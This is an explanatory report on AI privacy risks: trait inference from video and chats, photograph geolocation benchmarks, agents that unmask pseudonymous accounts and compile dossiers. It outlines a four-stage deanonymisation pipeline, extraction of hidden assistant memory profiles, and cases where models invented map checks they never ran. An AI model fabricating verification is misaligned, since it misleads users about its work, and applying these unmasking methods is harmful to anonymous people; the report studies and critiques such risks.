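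The claim about video is the boldest and has the weakest support. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls AI models "superhuman" at inferring personal traits from everyday videos. The study collected 508 videos from 58 people in China and had both models and 60 human volunteers guess seven traits of whoever made them. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on occupation was 76.9%, against 29.9% for the humans. But the models could answer "unknown", and GPT-4o mini did so in 96.5% of cases, while the humans always guessed.

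Qwen-VL-Plus, a model that usually answered, gives a fairer comparison. If its "unknown" answers count as wrong, it got about 32% of occupations right, barely more than the humans, and 37% of ages, compared with the humans' 56%. Zhang and colleagues report the abstentions and conclude that many of the videos didn't contain enough evidence. The clips were ordinary ones that nobody had picked for being revealing, and the more cautious models usually gave no answer about the person's income or marital status.

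### Chats and personalised assistants

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested what a model could infer from conversations about mental health. The model's first guess was right for 80.4% of demographic and economic traits and 74.6% of mental-health traits, which people tend to express indirectly or with hedges. Among commonly inferred traits, it was least accurate on how often someone gets social or emotional support, at 39.6%.

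Models can sometimes infer personal traits from a single query. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) gave a model one query and had it choose a trait of the user, such as occupation, religion or politics, from a list of plausible values. The model chose correctly 55% of the time, though choosing from a list is easier than guessing without one.

In these two cases the guesser reads what the user wrote. Newer research examines what an outsider can learn without reading any of it. Many assistants now keep a profile of their user, built from past conversations, and some deal with other people on the user's behalf. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) consider a colleague or supplier who can send the assistant ordinary requests and see its replies, but cannot see the profile or ask about it. Suppose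 the colleague asks for a restaurant and the assistant suggests vegetarian places, though nobody mentioned diet. That might be chance, but if the assistant also orders vegetarian catering for a meeting, the most likely explanation is something in the profile.

Li and colleagues automated this reasoning and tested it on four benchmarks with three different memory systems. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall into a score with a maximum of 1. Their method reached 0.62, compared with 0.10 for the best of seven existing attacks. The first reply alone revealed almost nothing, scoring 0.003 on a smaller test set. With about 15 follow-up requests, choosing each one based on the previous answers reached 0.65, while a fixed list of questions reached 0.28.

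They then tried memory services from Google, Amazon and the start-up Mem0, loaded with invented users' histories. Their method scored 0.50 on average and the best rival 0.18. The test was small, with 20 facts per service, and on Google's service the margin was within the statistical error. They counted only facts they had confirmed the service had kept, so the scores measure how well a stored fact can be recovered, not how much a service stores. Still, an outsider could recover part of what was stored, despite the usual reassurance that an assistant keeps only a summary and never shows it to anyone.

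## How well can models work out where a photograph was taken?

People have long used a photograph's contents to work out where it was taken. Frederick Cook claimed to have made the first ascent of Denali, in Alaska, in 1906, and offered as proof a picture he said showed the summit. Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) recount in *GeoRC* that a later investigation helped discredit his claim by matching the picture to a different mountain.

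Two groups of people now often work out where photographs were taken. Open-source investigators, such as the journalists at Bellingcat, do it to check where pictures and videos of wars and crimes come from. Players of the online game GeoGuessr do it for fun. The game shows them a place in Google Street View and scores them on how close their guess on a map is to the right spot. Claims that models do better or worse than people usually refer to one of these two groups, and the choice of group matters to the comparison.

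### How an investigator finds the place

An investigator starts by listing features of the picture that vary by place, such as the language on signs, road markings, utility poles, roofs, plants and soil. The expert GeoGuessr players in GeoRC cited roadside infrastructure most often, then vegetation and architecture. One recognised Panama from the yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge. In another scene, snow poles pointed to the Nordic countries, and the long dashes at the edge of the road pointed to Norway, because Sweden's are short.

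The next step is to form a hypothesis, which should start broad. Short bollards with a black cap could be in Austria or several former Yugoslav countries, so a careful player considers all of them until another clue narrows the list. Bellingcat says its *Online Masterclass in Visual Intelligence* teaches investigators to build and test hypotheses instead of relying on intuition.

The investigator then searches maps, satellite pictures and street imagery for a spot that fits. A legible shop name can identify the place in minutes. Without one, the investigator may have to rely on the shape of the land. One GeoRC expert, sure that a scene was in Argentina, compared the angle of the road with the angle of the ridge and found that Provincial Route 1 in San Luis fitted well. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), by fact-checkers at the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), notes that if the first guess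 is wrong, further searching tends to collect material that supports it.

A candidate location matches a photograph only when fixed features agree, such as the bend in the road, the spacing of the windows and the line of the hills. One clear mismatch outweighs several resemblances, because many streets look alike. Maps can also mislead. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) shows a Russian military facility near St Petersburg hidden on Yandex Maps by copied squares of fake forest. Other providers' imagery showed the buildings.

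Finally, the investigator checks the claimed time against the shadows, and a second person tries to confirm the location, ideally without seeing the investigator's reasoning.

### What a shadow gives away

A shadow shows how high the sun is, which depends on the latitude, the date and the time of day. Suppose a 2-metre pole casts a 2-metre shadow on an equinox at solar noon, the moment when the sun is highest. The sun's elevation h follows from

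tan h = height of pole / length of shadow = 2 / 2 = 1

so h is 45 degrees. On an equinox the noon sun is directly over the equator, and its elevation anywhere else is 90 degrees minus the latitude. The photographer must have been at 45 degrees north or 45 degrees south. If the picture also shows which way north is, the shadow decides between them, because at noon it points north in one case and south in the other.

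On other dates the calculation needs one more number, the latitude δ at which the sun is overhead that day:

h = 90° − |φ − δ|

φ is the photographer's latitude, which is negative south of the equator. At the June solstice δ is 23.4 degrees, so the same pole and shadow would put the photographer at 68.4 degrees north or 21.6 degrees south.

The shadow gives only a latitude, and 45 degrees north passes close to both Turin and Minneapolis. Perspective also makes lengths in a photograph hard to measure, and reading the shadow as 2.1 metres instead of 2 shifts the latitude by about 155 kilometres. Shadows are therefore more useful for ruling places out than for finding where a photograph was taken.

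Investigators often run the calculation the other way, to learn when somebody took a picture whose location they already know. On an equinox,

sin h = cos φ × cos H

where H is how far the earth has turned from its position at solar noon, at 15 degrees an hour. If the 2-metre pole at 45 degrees north has a 4-metre shadow, the sun is at 26.6 degrees and H is about 51 degrees. It was therefore about 3 hours 23 minutes before or after solar noon, and anybody who says the picture shows midday is mistaken.

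### The first tests

*Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?*, a Bellingcat article republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes geolocation as one of the main methods of open-source research and says it can be time-consuming. This made it an obvious task to try with a chatbot. AI companies initially made modest claims about this ability. Alan Ritter, a co-author of *GeoRC*, told Georgia Tech that OpenAI had described GPT-4 Vision as able to recognise a city or a famous monument and little else, but his own tests contradicted this.

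By April 2025, Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, thought that models had improved dramatically since Bellingcat first tested them in 2023. He called the change "the difference between a hand whisk and an electric whisk" and added that somebody still had to check the result (reposted in Willison, 2025).

In June 2025 Bellingcat gave each of 20 models the same 25 unpublished holiday photographs from its own staff and scored each answer from 0 to 10. It compared them with Google Lens, a reverse image search tool that looks for pictures similar to the one submitted. Models instead mostly seem to put what they see into words, search the web for those words and refine the search as they go, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. Map Room Blog's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google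 Lens in the June test and all the others did worse.

GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Bellingcat repeated the test two months later with 24 models. Bellingcat dropped five photographs that it had printed in the June article, because a model might since have found them there. Google's AI Mode, a search feature, came first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the older OpenAI model that had come first in June. One photograph showed a beach hotel in front of a Ferris wheel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. Most older models had named the right country but chosen Scheveningen, a resort with a Ferris wheel on its pier. The strongest GPT-5 versions chose France, and only AI Mode identified the town.

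### Better than which people?

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the best models were "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". The claim appears in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, which is about how models could help an intelligence agency find someone.

Anthropic took 6,000 geotagged photographs from Flickr, balanced them across continents and removed pictures that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. For each guess, the models saw one still image without its metadata and could not search the web. Anthropic compared their results with published results from 458 GeoGuessr matches.

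| Model or player | Median error | Placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01% of players) | 151 km | – |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 km | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (a Chinese model that anyone can download) | 385 km | 16.7% |
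| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | – |

Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have the same median error, but Kimi K3 got within a kilometre of the true location far more often. A model can be good at finding the general area but poor at finding the exact spot, or the other way round.

Anthropic acknowledges that the players and the models did not see the same pictures. The players had the advantage of being able to look around and move. The models were given Flickr photos, which often show famous places and so may be easier to locate. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) rejected another test set from the same Flickr collection because it had too many landmarks for privacy research. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

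Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, made a closer comparison, using 42 rounds from the GeoGuessr world championship finals of 2023 and 2024. Their software let 23 models turn, zoom and walk through the same Street View scenes as the finalists. GeoGuessr awards up to 5,000 points, by a formula that researchers have worked out from the game's behaviour:

points = 5,000 × e^(−d / 1,492)

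where d is the error in kilometres. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, which corresponds to an error of 207 km. The finalists averaged 4,770, or 70 km. That flatters the humans, because Mao and colleagues counted only the better of the two finalists' guesses in each round. But the finalists had a minute for each round, and the models could take up to 40 steps. The Mythos models were not among the 23.

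Much of the difference between models in this test came from how often they answered. Across all models, nearly half of the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model abstained or used up its 40 steps without naming a place. On a second set of 80 locations, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 scored poorly overall, but when they answered they averaged more points than GPT-5.4, which answered every time. They probably answered only the easier locations. A low score that comes from abstaining is less reassuring for someone worried about being found, because another prompt may get the model to answer.

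Neither comparison includes investigators who have an afternoon to use a search engine and satellite maps, so neither shows that the models beat people who can look things up. The models may well have overtaken most GeoGuessr players, and Anthropic's wording is fair if "human" means someone guessing from memory under a time limit.

### Bellingcat's test of October 2026

Bellingcat responded to Anthropic's claim with a harder version of its own test, and Postma and Ramalho (2026) describe it in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*. The new version used 52 photographs that had never been put online and asked for a single pair of coordinates instead of a description of the place. Bellingcat tested models including Claude, Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT, Mistral and Kimi, as well as GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, and GeoCLIP, an older kind of program that matches pictures to places without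 generating text.

Postma and Ramalho scored the answers with two measures. GeoGuessr points show whether a model finds the right area, but they hardly distinguish good answers from excellent ones. By the formula above, a guess 500 metres out earns 4,998 points and a guess 5 km out earns 4,983, though the 5 km guess would be nearly useless to an investigator looking for a building. The other measure, the Mean Log Score, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards every tenfold reduction in error equally, so improving from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as improving from 500 km to 50 km.

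Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models put at least 10 of the 52 photographs within a kilometre of the right spot, and the best put more than half within 25 km. Postma and Ramalho call this a marked improvement on earlier models, but both the photographs and the scoring had changed since 2025, so the scores are not directly comparable. GeoSeer's fast version declined four pictures as unsuitable for geolocation, and a Mistral model declined one for lack of information. Kimi gave no coordinates for one picture, and Gemini timed out repeatedly on another.

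Even under favourable conditions, most of the guesses were more than a kilometre out. Postma and Ramalho conclude that models can narrow a search faster than a person can in some conditions, but that people still have to finish it, because a wrong location in military targeting can kill people and an organisation that publishes investigations depends on getting exact places right. Bellingcat's staff do this work for a living and have an interest in the conclusion, just as Anthropic has an interest in its models looking impressive. But the two sets of figures are similar, at 19% (10 of 52 photographs) for Bellingcat's test and 23.7% for Anthropic's best model.

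Bellingcat is also building tools and instructions for AI agents that do geolocation, and says that early tests are promising. These may matter more than the next model, because an agent can compare its guess with maps, as an investigator does, whereas Anthropic's models worked from a single look at the picture.

### Right answers and bad reasons

An investigator can check a location quickly if whoever found it gives accurate reasons. To test whether models give accurate reasons, Talreja and colleagues recruited Radu Casapu, the 2025 GeoGuessr world champion, and two players from the game's top 0.01%. The three wrote 800 explanations of how they had placed 500 Street View scenes. They all worked on the same 150 scenes and split the rest.

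The best model was close to the experts at naming the country. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 91.2% of scenes, Gemini 3 Pro for 90.4% and GPT-5 for 88.4%. The experts scored 97.3%, 96.7% and 90.0%, so one of them did slightly worse than the best model. Four small models that anyone can download scored between 58% and 69%.

The models and experts were further apart in their explanations. Talreja and colleagues had a language model compare each reason in a model's explanation with the experts' reasons and score the overlap out of 100. Two experts explaining the same scene scored about 57 against each other, and the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. As a baseline for guesswork, the researchers gave a language model the correct country and city but not the picture, and had it make up reasons. It scored 18, while Llama 3.2, which could see the picture, scored 24. GPT-4.1 gave the best reasons but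 named the right country for only 77.8% of scenes, well behind Gemini, so a model's skill at explaining is a poor guide to its accuracy.

The scores are rough. The automatic judge typically differed from human graders by about 12 points on a single explanation, almost as much as the gap between GPT-4.1 and the experts. Averaging 800 explanations removes most of the random error, but not any consistent bias. The experts also listed only the few clues they needed, so a model that identified different, equally valid clues would lose points.

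Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a Czech road in Germany because it treated a white roadside post as uniquely German. The best models described road signs that were not in the picture. Gemini correctly placed one scene in Ukraine, but its explanation cited a Google Maps search that confirmed the exact spot, although it had no access to any tools. Models also missed small details that the experts relied on, such as distant poles and faint lines on the road. Talreja and colleagues suggest that the models may lose such details when they compress the image. They also think that the models often choose a country first and then generate reasons to support it.

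Models have invented similar checks in other tests. 澎湃新闻 tried six tools and reports that ChatGPT later admitted it had not really matched a picture against the three-dimensional terrain in Google Earth. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, by Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro identifying a street in Copenhagen from a mural, a shop called Nordic Abaya and a bus stop display, and then confirming the viewpoint with maps and Street View. But the paper describes giving the models only a picture and a prompt, so Gemini probably invented the confirmation too, even though its answer was right.

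A wrong answer that includes "Google Maps confirms this" is worse than an ordinary mistake because it gives readers good reason to stop checking. Models can also explain wrong answers as convincingly as right ones. Di Gisi and colleagues gave Gemini a photograph of Marzamemi, a fishing village in Sicily. With one prompt, Gemini placed it in Tyre, Lebanon, citing palm trees, an arched building and the light at sunset. With another, it chose a beach in Crete, partly because it mistook a red building on an islet for a Greek chapel.

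### Has the model seen the picture before?

A model's training data may include a test photograph, perhaps with a caption naming the place, so a correct answer could come from memorisation. Researchers call this contamination. Recognising a street from other people's pictures of it is not contamination, because that is general knowledge.

Mao and colleagues checked whether models had memorised the championship rounds, which organisers had broadcast, by comparing the models' scores on those rounds with their scores on 80 locations that the researchers chose themselves. Memorisation should have made the models do better on the championship rounds, but 19 of the 23 did worse. Anthropic repeated its test with pictures from after its models' training cutoff and got similar results.

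Even when the test picture is new, the training data may contain other pictures by the same person. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, call this photographer leakage. People often upload many pictures of the same village, taken with the same camera and in the same style. A system that recognises the photographer's style can then give the right location without recognising the place.

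Jiang and colleagues checked five standard benchmarks. In four, between 56% and 98% of the test pictures came from photographers who also had pictures in the reference data, which specialised geolocation systems train on or search for similar images. The team then rebuilt the reference data for two benchmarks to exclude photographers from the test set. As a control, they made another version by removing the same number of pictures at random.

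These are the results for naming the country on 5,000 street-level pictures that users had uploaded to the mapping site Mapillary:

| System | Standard reference data | Photographers separated |
|---|---|---|
| PLONK (specialised) | 73.6% | 46.9% |
| GeoRanker (specialised) | 70.8% | 47.8% |
| Copying the location of the most similar picture | 70.7% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general) | 66.4% | 66.4% |
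| GPT-6.1 Sol (general) | 57.9% | 57.9% |

PLONK fell from first place to fourth, while Gemini and GPT rose to first and second. The general models' scores stayed the same because they do not use the reference data. Removing random pictures made almost no difference, so the collection's smaller size cannot explain PLONK's drop.

Jiang and colleagues traced the effect to the matching step. When a Mapillary picture's photographer was in the database, the best match was by the same person 58% of the time, compared with 32% for a search that ignored who had taken the pictures. For Flickr pictures whose best match was by the same photographer, they replaced that match with the best one by somebody else. The share placed within a kilometre fell from 78% to 5%.

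GeoRanker beat Gemini by six percentage points on Flickr pictures whose photographers were in its database, and lost by nine on the others. People who judged the threat from the old rankings would therefore have worried about specialised research software and paid less attention to the chatbots that anyone can use. The leakage is a fault in the test, but a system that recognises people's photographs is a real danger to those who have already posted many geotagged pictures.

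The general models may have a milder version of the same advantage, but nobody outside the companies knows whose pictures they trained on. Anthropic's 6,000 photographs come from the same large Flickr collection as one of the benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues rebuilt. Testing a model on pictures newer than its training data ensures that it hasn't memorized those pictures, but it may still have trained on earlier ones by the same photographers.

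Photographs that have never been online are the cleanest test, but the samples so far are small. Di Gisi and colleagues tried nine models on 100 private photographs, nearly all from Europe and a few from Mexico. With the simplest prompt, Gemini 3 Pro named the exact place for 66% of the photographs (naming the right city counted as exact), came within 50 km for 78% and got the country right for 93%. However, the scores probably rest on only 41 photographs, because nearly every percentage in the results tables matches a count out of 41, which would be very unlikely if all 100 had been scored. In that case, the true rate behind the 66% could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 78%.

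Fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻 tested six AI tools on ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country. The free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-6 with web search, had a median error of 390 metres and placed six of the ten within a kilometre. Gemini's median error was 259 km. GeoSeer and the Chinese chatbot Doubao earned the most GeoGuessr points, because they were steadier across the ten pictures and the points hardly reward precision. The fact-checkers had expected a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles to be the easiest to place, but it came seventh in the tools' combined scores because Gemini placed it in Japan. All six tools got within a kilometre on a Spanish scene that the fact-checkers had expected to be of middling difficulty. People who check their own photographs for clues to where they were taken before posting them may therefore worry about the wrong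 ones. With ten pictures and one run, the result is little more than an anecdote, as the fact-checkers say.

### The country, the city and the house

A claim that a model can tell where a photograph was taken may mean that it can name the country, the city or the building. Accuracy falls steeply from each of these to the next. The table gives the best result on each set of photographs, sometimes from different models.

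| Photographs | Within 1 km | Wider area | Right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 from Flickr (Anthropic's test) | 23.7% | half within 37 km | – |
| 4,536 from Flickr, photographers separated | 24.3% | – | – |
| 525 ordinary scenes without landmarks | 25.7% | 58.5% within 25 km | – |
| 52 never published (Bellingcat's test) | at least 19% | over 50% within 25 km | – |
| Private photographs, mostly European | – | 83% within 50 km | 95% |
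| 500 Street View scenes | – | – | 91.2% |
| 5,000 from Mapillary | – | – | 66.4% |

A good model places roughly one outdoor picture in four within a kilometre of where it was taken, and perhaps half or slightly more within 25 km. The one-kilometre figure is surprisingly similar across tests, given how much the photographs differ. The share placed in the right country varies more, and this is due more to differences between the photographs than between the models. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) found that models were more accurate in richer, heavily photographed regions.

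The third row comes from Shi and colleagues, who removed famous landmarks and anything that stated the location. Their 525 pictures included residential streets and people, as social media posts do. They had models list the clues first and then reason from region to street. Climate, terrain and building density were enough to find the region. To get within a kilometre, the models depended on small, distinctive details, and Shi and colleagues also built a defence that edits only those details. Locating each picture cost about 17 cents with Gemini 3 Flash, the more accurate of their two models. Companies also sell dedicated geolocation tools, such as GeoSpy, to police forces.

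A distinctive detail can also lead a model to guess the wrong continent. In Anthropic's example, a photograph showed a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town. Mythos 5 located it correctly, but Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 matched it to a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet then answered Wellington, and Opus answered Melbourne, apparently through a further mistake.

In a city, locating a photograph to within a kilometre is far from enough to find someone's house. A circle with that radius covers 3.1 square kilometres, which is home to nearly 16,000 people at a density of 5,000 per square kilometre. Knowing that someone lives there provides about 19 of the 33 bits of information needed to single out one person on earth, so a few more facts may be enough to identify them. A stalker who already knows what the victim looks like may need only the neighbourhood. In the countryside,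 the same circle might contain three farms.

Anthropic also tested how well models find people's homes from text instead of pictures. It took a week of old geotagged tweets from each of 1,697 users and treated the place each person had tweeted from most as their home. Six models tried to find it with a search tool. The best had a median error of 20 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York, and at least one of the six came within a kilometre for 135 users, or 8%. Most of the 135 had named a dormitory, a venue or a street. Another 17 had revealed their location only through clues such as slang, local events, transit lines and sports teams. Anthropic attributed the remaining 23 mostly to luck, because the model had named the centre of the right city and the user happened to live nearby.

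## Can AI agents unmask an anonymous account or compile a dossier?

AI agents can unmask anonymous accounts and compile dossiers cheaply, although most of the people they have succeeded with were not trying to hide. An agent here is a language model that can use tools such as web search and work through many steps without supervision. It can unmask an account by searching for the name of the person behind pseudonymous posts, or compile a dossier by starting from a name and collecting whatever it can about that person.

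### Naming Hacker News users

Lermen and colleagues tested unmasking on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the results could be checked. A language model summarised each user's comments into a profile, removing the user's name, handles, links and anything else that pointed directly to them. The profile kept employers, universities, interests and the names of people the user knew. An agent then tried to find each user on the open web.

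The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 (67% recall). It named 25 people wrongly (90% precision) and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, one of academics and one of people discussing their careers, recall was between 25% and 52% and precision between 72% and 90%.

Lermen and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this test. When an agent searches the open web, no one can separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. The test also produces only one precision figure and one recall figure, so it doesn't show how one changes with the other. They therefore built a second system that doesn't use the web and instead tries to identify which profiles in two fixed collections belong to the same person.

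### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

The second system works in four stages.

In the extraction stage, a language model reads everything an account has posted and briefly describes whatever could help identify the author, such as demographics, interests, writing style and details they let slip. Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix attack didn't need this stage because the film ratings were already in a table.

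**Search.** A different kind of model turns each description into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Computers compare these lists quickly, so the system can check one description against tens of thousands of candidates and keep only the closest. It kept 100 in the Hacker News test and 15 in a later Reddit test.

The **Reason** step is needed because the right person is often on the shortlist but not at the top. A cheap model reads the shortlist and picks the most likely candidate, or none, and a stronger model then closely compares that candidate with the unknown writer. Lermen and colleagues give an invented example from a film forum, where the unknown writer loved an actor in a rooftop fight scene. The model picks a candidate who praised the same actor in the same scene over one who gave the film a similar rating without mentioning the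 actor and one who thought the actor ruined the film.

**Calibrate.** The system now has a best guess for most accounts, but some of the guesses are wrong. The stronger model gives each match a confidence score, and the operator discards matches below a chosen level. For the later Reddit test, a small model compared the proposed matches two at a time and ranked them based on the results. That method needs thousands of accounts, so it suits someone unmasking a whole site but doesn't work against a single target.

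### How many people the system found

In the main test, the system received 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find each person's account among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. A stalker or an employer who starts with a name would have the same problem. The table shows recall at three levels of precision.

| System | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, adapted from the Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
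| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| All four stages, brief reasoning | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| All four stages, long reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At the strictest setting, the full system found about 445 of the 987 people and gave four or five wrong answers. Searching alone shortlisted many of the right people, but the similarity of two embeddings is a poor sign of whether a match is correct. The operator therefore had to discard most of the good matches to remove the bad ones. The strongest model in the test was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, and newer models would probably do better.

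The jump from 0.1% to 45.1% exaggerates how far language models outperform older methods. The Netflix attack was designed for film ratings, so Lermen and colleagues had to give it a list of 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers. Much of what identifies a forum user doesn't fit such a list.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, returned to the Netflix data for a fairer comparison between an agent with plain-language instructions and the older method, which uses a carefully designed formula. They drew 1,000 subscribers at random and took two to eight ratings from each. They then gave every rating an even chance of moving by one star and shifted every date by up to 21 days. The agent and the older method each had to find the subscriber the ratings came from.

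| Ratings known | Older method | GPT-5 agent | Claude 4.5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With eight ratings, a formula from 2008 does as well as a language model. GPT-5 was clearly better only with two ratings, where it made more use of weak evidence such as how close the dates were. Claude 4.5 did worse than the formula with two ratings, and its results varied widely between the three samples. Ko and colleagues' headline comparison is 79.2% for the language model against 56.0% for the formula, but the 56.0% comes from a version that allowed for date errors of only up to 14 days, while the test shifted dates by up to 21.

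So language models add little when there is plenty of data and it is already in a table. Their advantage is that they can read ordinary writing and don't require the user to design a formula.

### Bigger crowds and thinner evidence

Finding someone gets harder as the number of candidates grows. At 90% precision, the full system found 68.3% of people among 1,000 Hacker News accounts and 55.2% among 89,000, while search alone found 47.6% and 26.6%. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that the full system would find about 45% among a million accounts and 27% among 100 million. The full system's measured decline is slow, so a forum's size alone would not protect its users.

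The amount of usable evidence matters more. The test on Reddit film fans, described earlier, covered 9,781 users, and the system could use only their opinions of films. It found 8.5% of users at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%, compared with 45.1% for the Hacker News users. The older method found none of the film fans at 99% precision. For nearly half of them, only one film appeared in both sets of posts that the system had to match.

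A third test was closer to the case of someone who abandons an account and opens a new one. Lermen and colleagues split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into two parts a year apart, so that the parts didn't discuss the same news or the same events in the writer's life. They then hid the later parts among those of 5,000 other users. The system still matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. It relied mainly on what people wrote about, so disguising one's style would probably be a weak defence.

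### Why careful users should be harder to find

Lermen and colleagues warn that their test users were easier to identify than most. People who link to their LinkedIn page may not have cared about anonymity, and so may have posted more freely. Two halves of one account also resemble each other more than a person's public account resembles their secret one. For ethical reasons, the team did not try to unmask anyone on Hacker News or Reddit who was really hiding. The recall figures are therefore probably too high for whistleblowers or abuse survivors, by an unknown amount.

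They expect the rate of wrong answers to carry over to real cases, because a well-calibrated system should not make more mistakes on an ordinary profile. Even if they are right, precision can fall when the system correctly identifies fewer people. At 99% precision on Hacker News, the system gave a wrong answer for roughly 0.46% of people. If recall fell from 45.1% to 5% because users were careful, and the rate of wrong answers stayed the same, precision would drop to about 92%.

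A larger problem is that everyone in the Hacker News test had an account to find. Someone unmasking strangers would often be looking for people who aren't in the collection, which can sharply lower precision, as the formula given earlier shows. Lermen and colleagues applied the formula to their year-gap test and report that, at 90% precision, the system would still identify at least 9% of the users who had a match, even if only one account in 10,000 had one.

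Their data can't support that result. To keep 90% precision at those odds, the system could wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the accounts without a match. The researchers tested 5,000 such accounts. Even if the system made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000, which would put its precision at about 1.5%. Lermen and colleagues do say that these estimates vary a lot when matches are rare. Someone who tries to unmask a whole site without knowing who is on it might collect far more wrong names than right ones.

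### People whose names had been removed

Two tests used people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had an AI system interview 125 scientists about how they used AI in their research, and published the transcripts after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), working alone, gave agents with web search the transcripts of 24 of the scientists and had them look for published papers that matched the projects described. Li identified six of the 24. The safeguards in the commercial models did not prevent this.

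Lermen and colleagues repeated the exercise with their own agent on transcripts from 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 people, but two of the transcripts contradicted what was publicly known about the person named, which left nine matches. In the other 22 cases, the model refused or gave no name. Lermen and colleagues judge that their agent found 50% more matches than Li's, but it also worked on more transcripts, and the success rates are almost the same (27% for theirs and 25% for Li's). Nobody can confirm either rate without asking the scientists, because both count matches that a human reader found convincing.

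Scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names. Ko and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify people with no such record, using search histories that the internet company AOL published in 2006 with numbers in place of names. They discarded histories in which people had searched for their own names or pasted in a CV, and chose 40 in which the same places, jobs or unusual interests kept coming up. The agent, built on Google's Gemini with web access, identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public records.

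The researchers chose promising histories, so the result of ten out of 40 doesn't show how many AOL users an agent could find. But it shows that searches typed almost twenty years ago, which AOL's users never meant anyone to read, can still lead to a name. In one case the agent combined a specialised profession, some local institutions and a few places the person went to. Each detail fitted many people, but public records contained only one person who fitted all of them. Identifying the person behind a history also links them to its searches about illness, debt, lawsuits and family trouble.

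Ko and colleagues also tested whether agents identify people without being asked to. They built pairs of files, one anonymised and one with names, that shared enough details to link one person in both. In some tests they asked the agent for an ordinary analysis, and in others they asked it to work out who the anonymous person was. Claude 4.5 linked the right person in 16 of 20 cases when given the ordinary request, and GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20 when asked directly. Ko and colleagues report that agents made the link more often when asked, but these two figures don't show how much more often because they come from different models.

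These files were constructed to contain exactly one right answer, which makes the task much easier than searching the web, but they resemble a common situation at work. An analyst who uploads an "anonymised" survey together with a staff list, wanting only a summary, could receive an answer that identifies who wrote what.

### From a name to a profile

AI agents can compile a dossier on someone whose name is already known. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts with a person's full name and affiliation, which a stranger could copy from a list of academic authors. They report that over 90% of the facts in its profiles were accurate, and that each profile took less than ten minutes and cost less than $3.

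Much of the material in such profiles comes from organisations that meant no harm, such as a university announcing its scholarship winners. Chen and colleagues point out that the person profiled usually can't make these publishers delete anything. The publishers have their own reasons for keeping the pages up, and each page looks harmless.

In the most detailed study, *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, published on 1 December 2026, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an agent that writes a long dossier using only sources that anyone can query online. Some of the same researchers had worked on the Hacker News tests. The team compared the agent with professional investigators in one experiment and asked volunteers to judge dossiers about themselves in a second.

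### Against three private investigators

Paleka and colleagues wrote 88 questions about the family, relationships, location and other personal details of seven people who had agreed to take part. They hired three professional private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour and could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. Antipov (2026) describes the contest in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a report for the Russian security news site SecurityLab.

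The investigators answered 55% of the questions correctly, and an average investigation took about four hours and cost $284. The agent reached the same score for $16. When its budget rose to an average of $70 per person, it answered 78% correctly. It also got 15 questions right that none of the investigators had.

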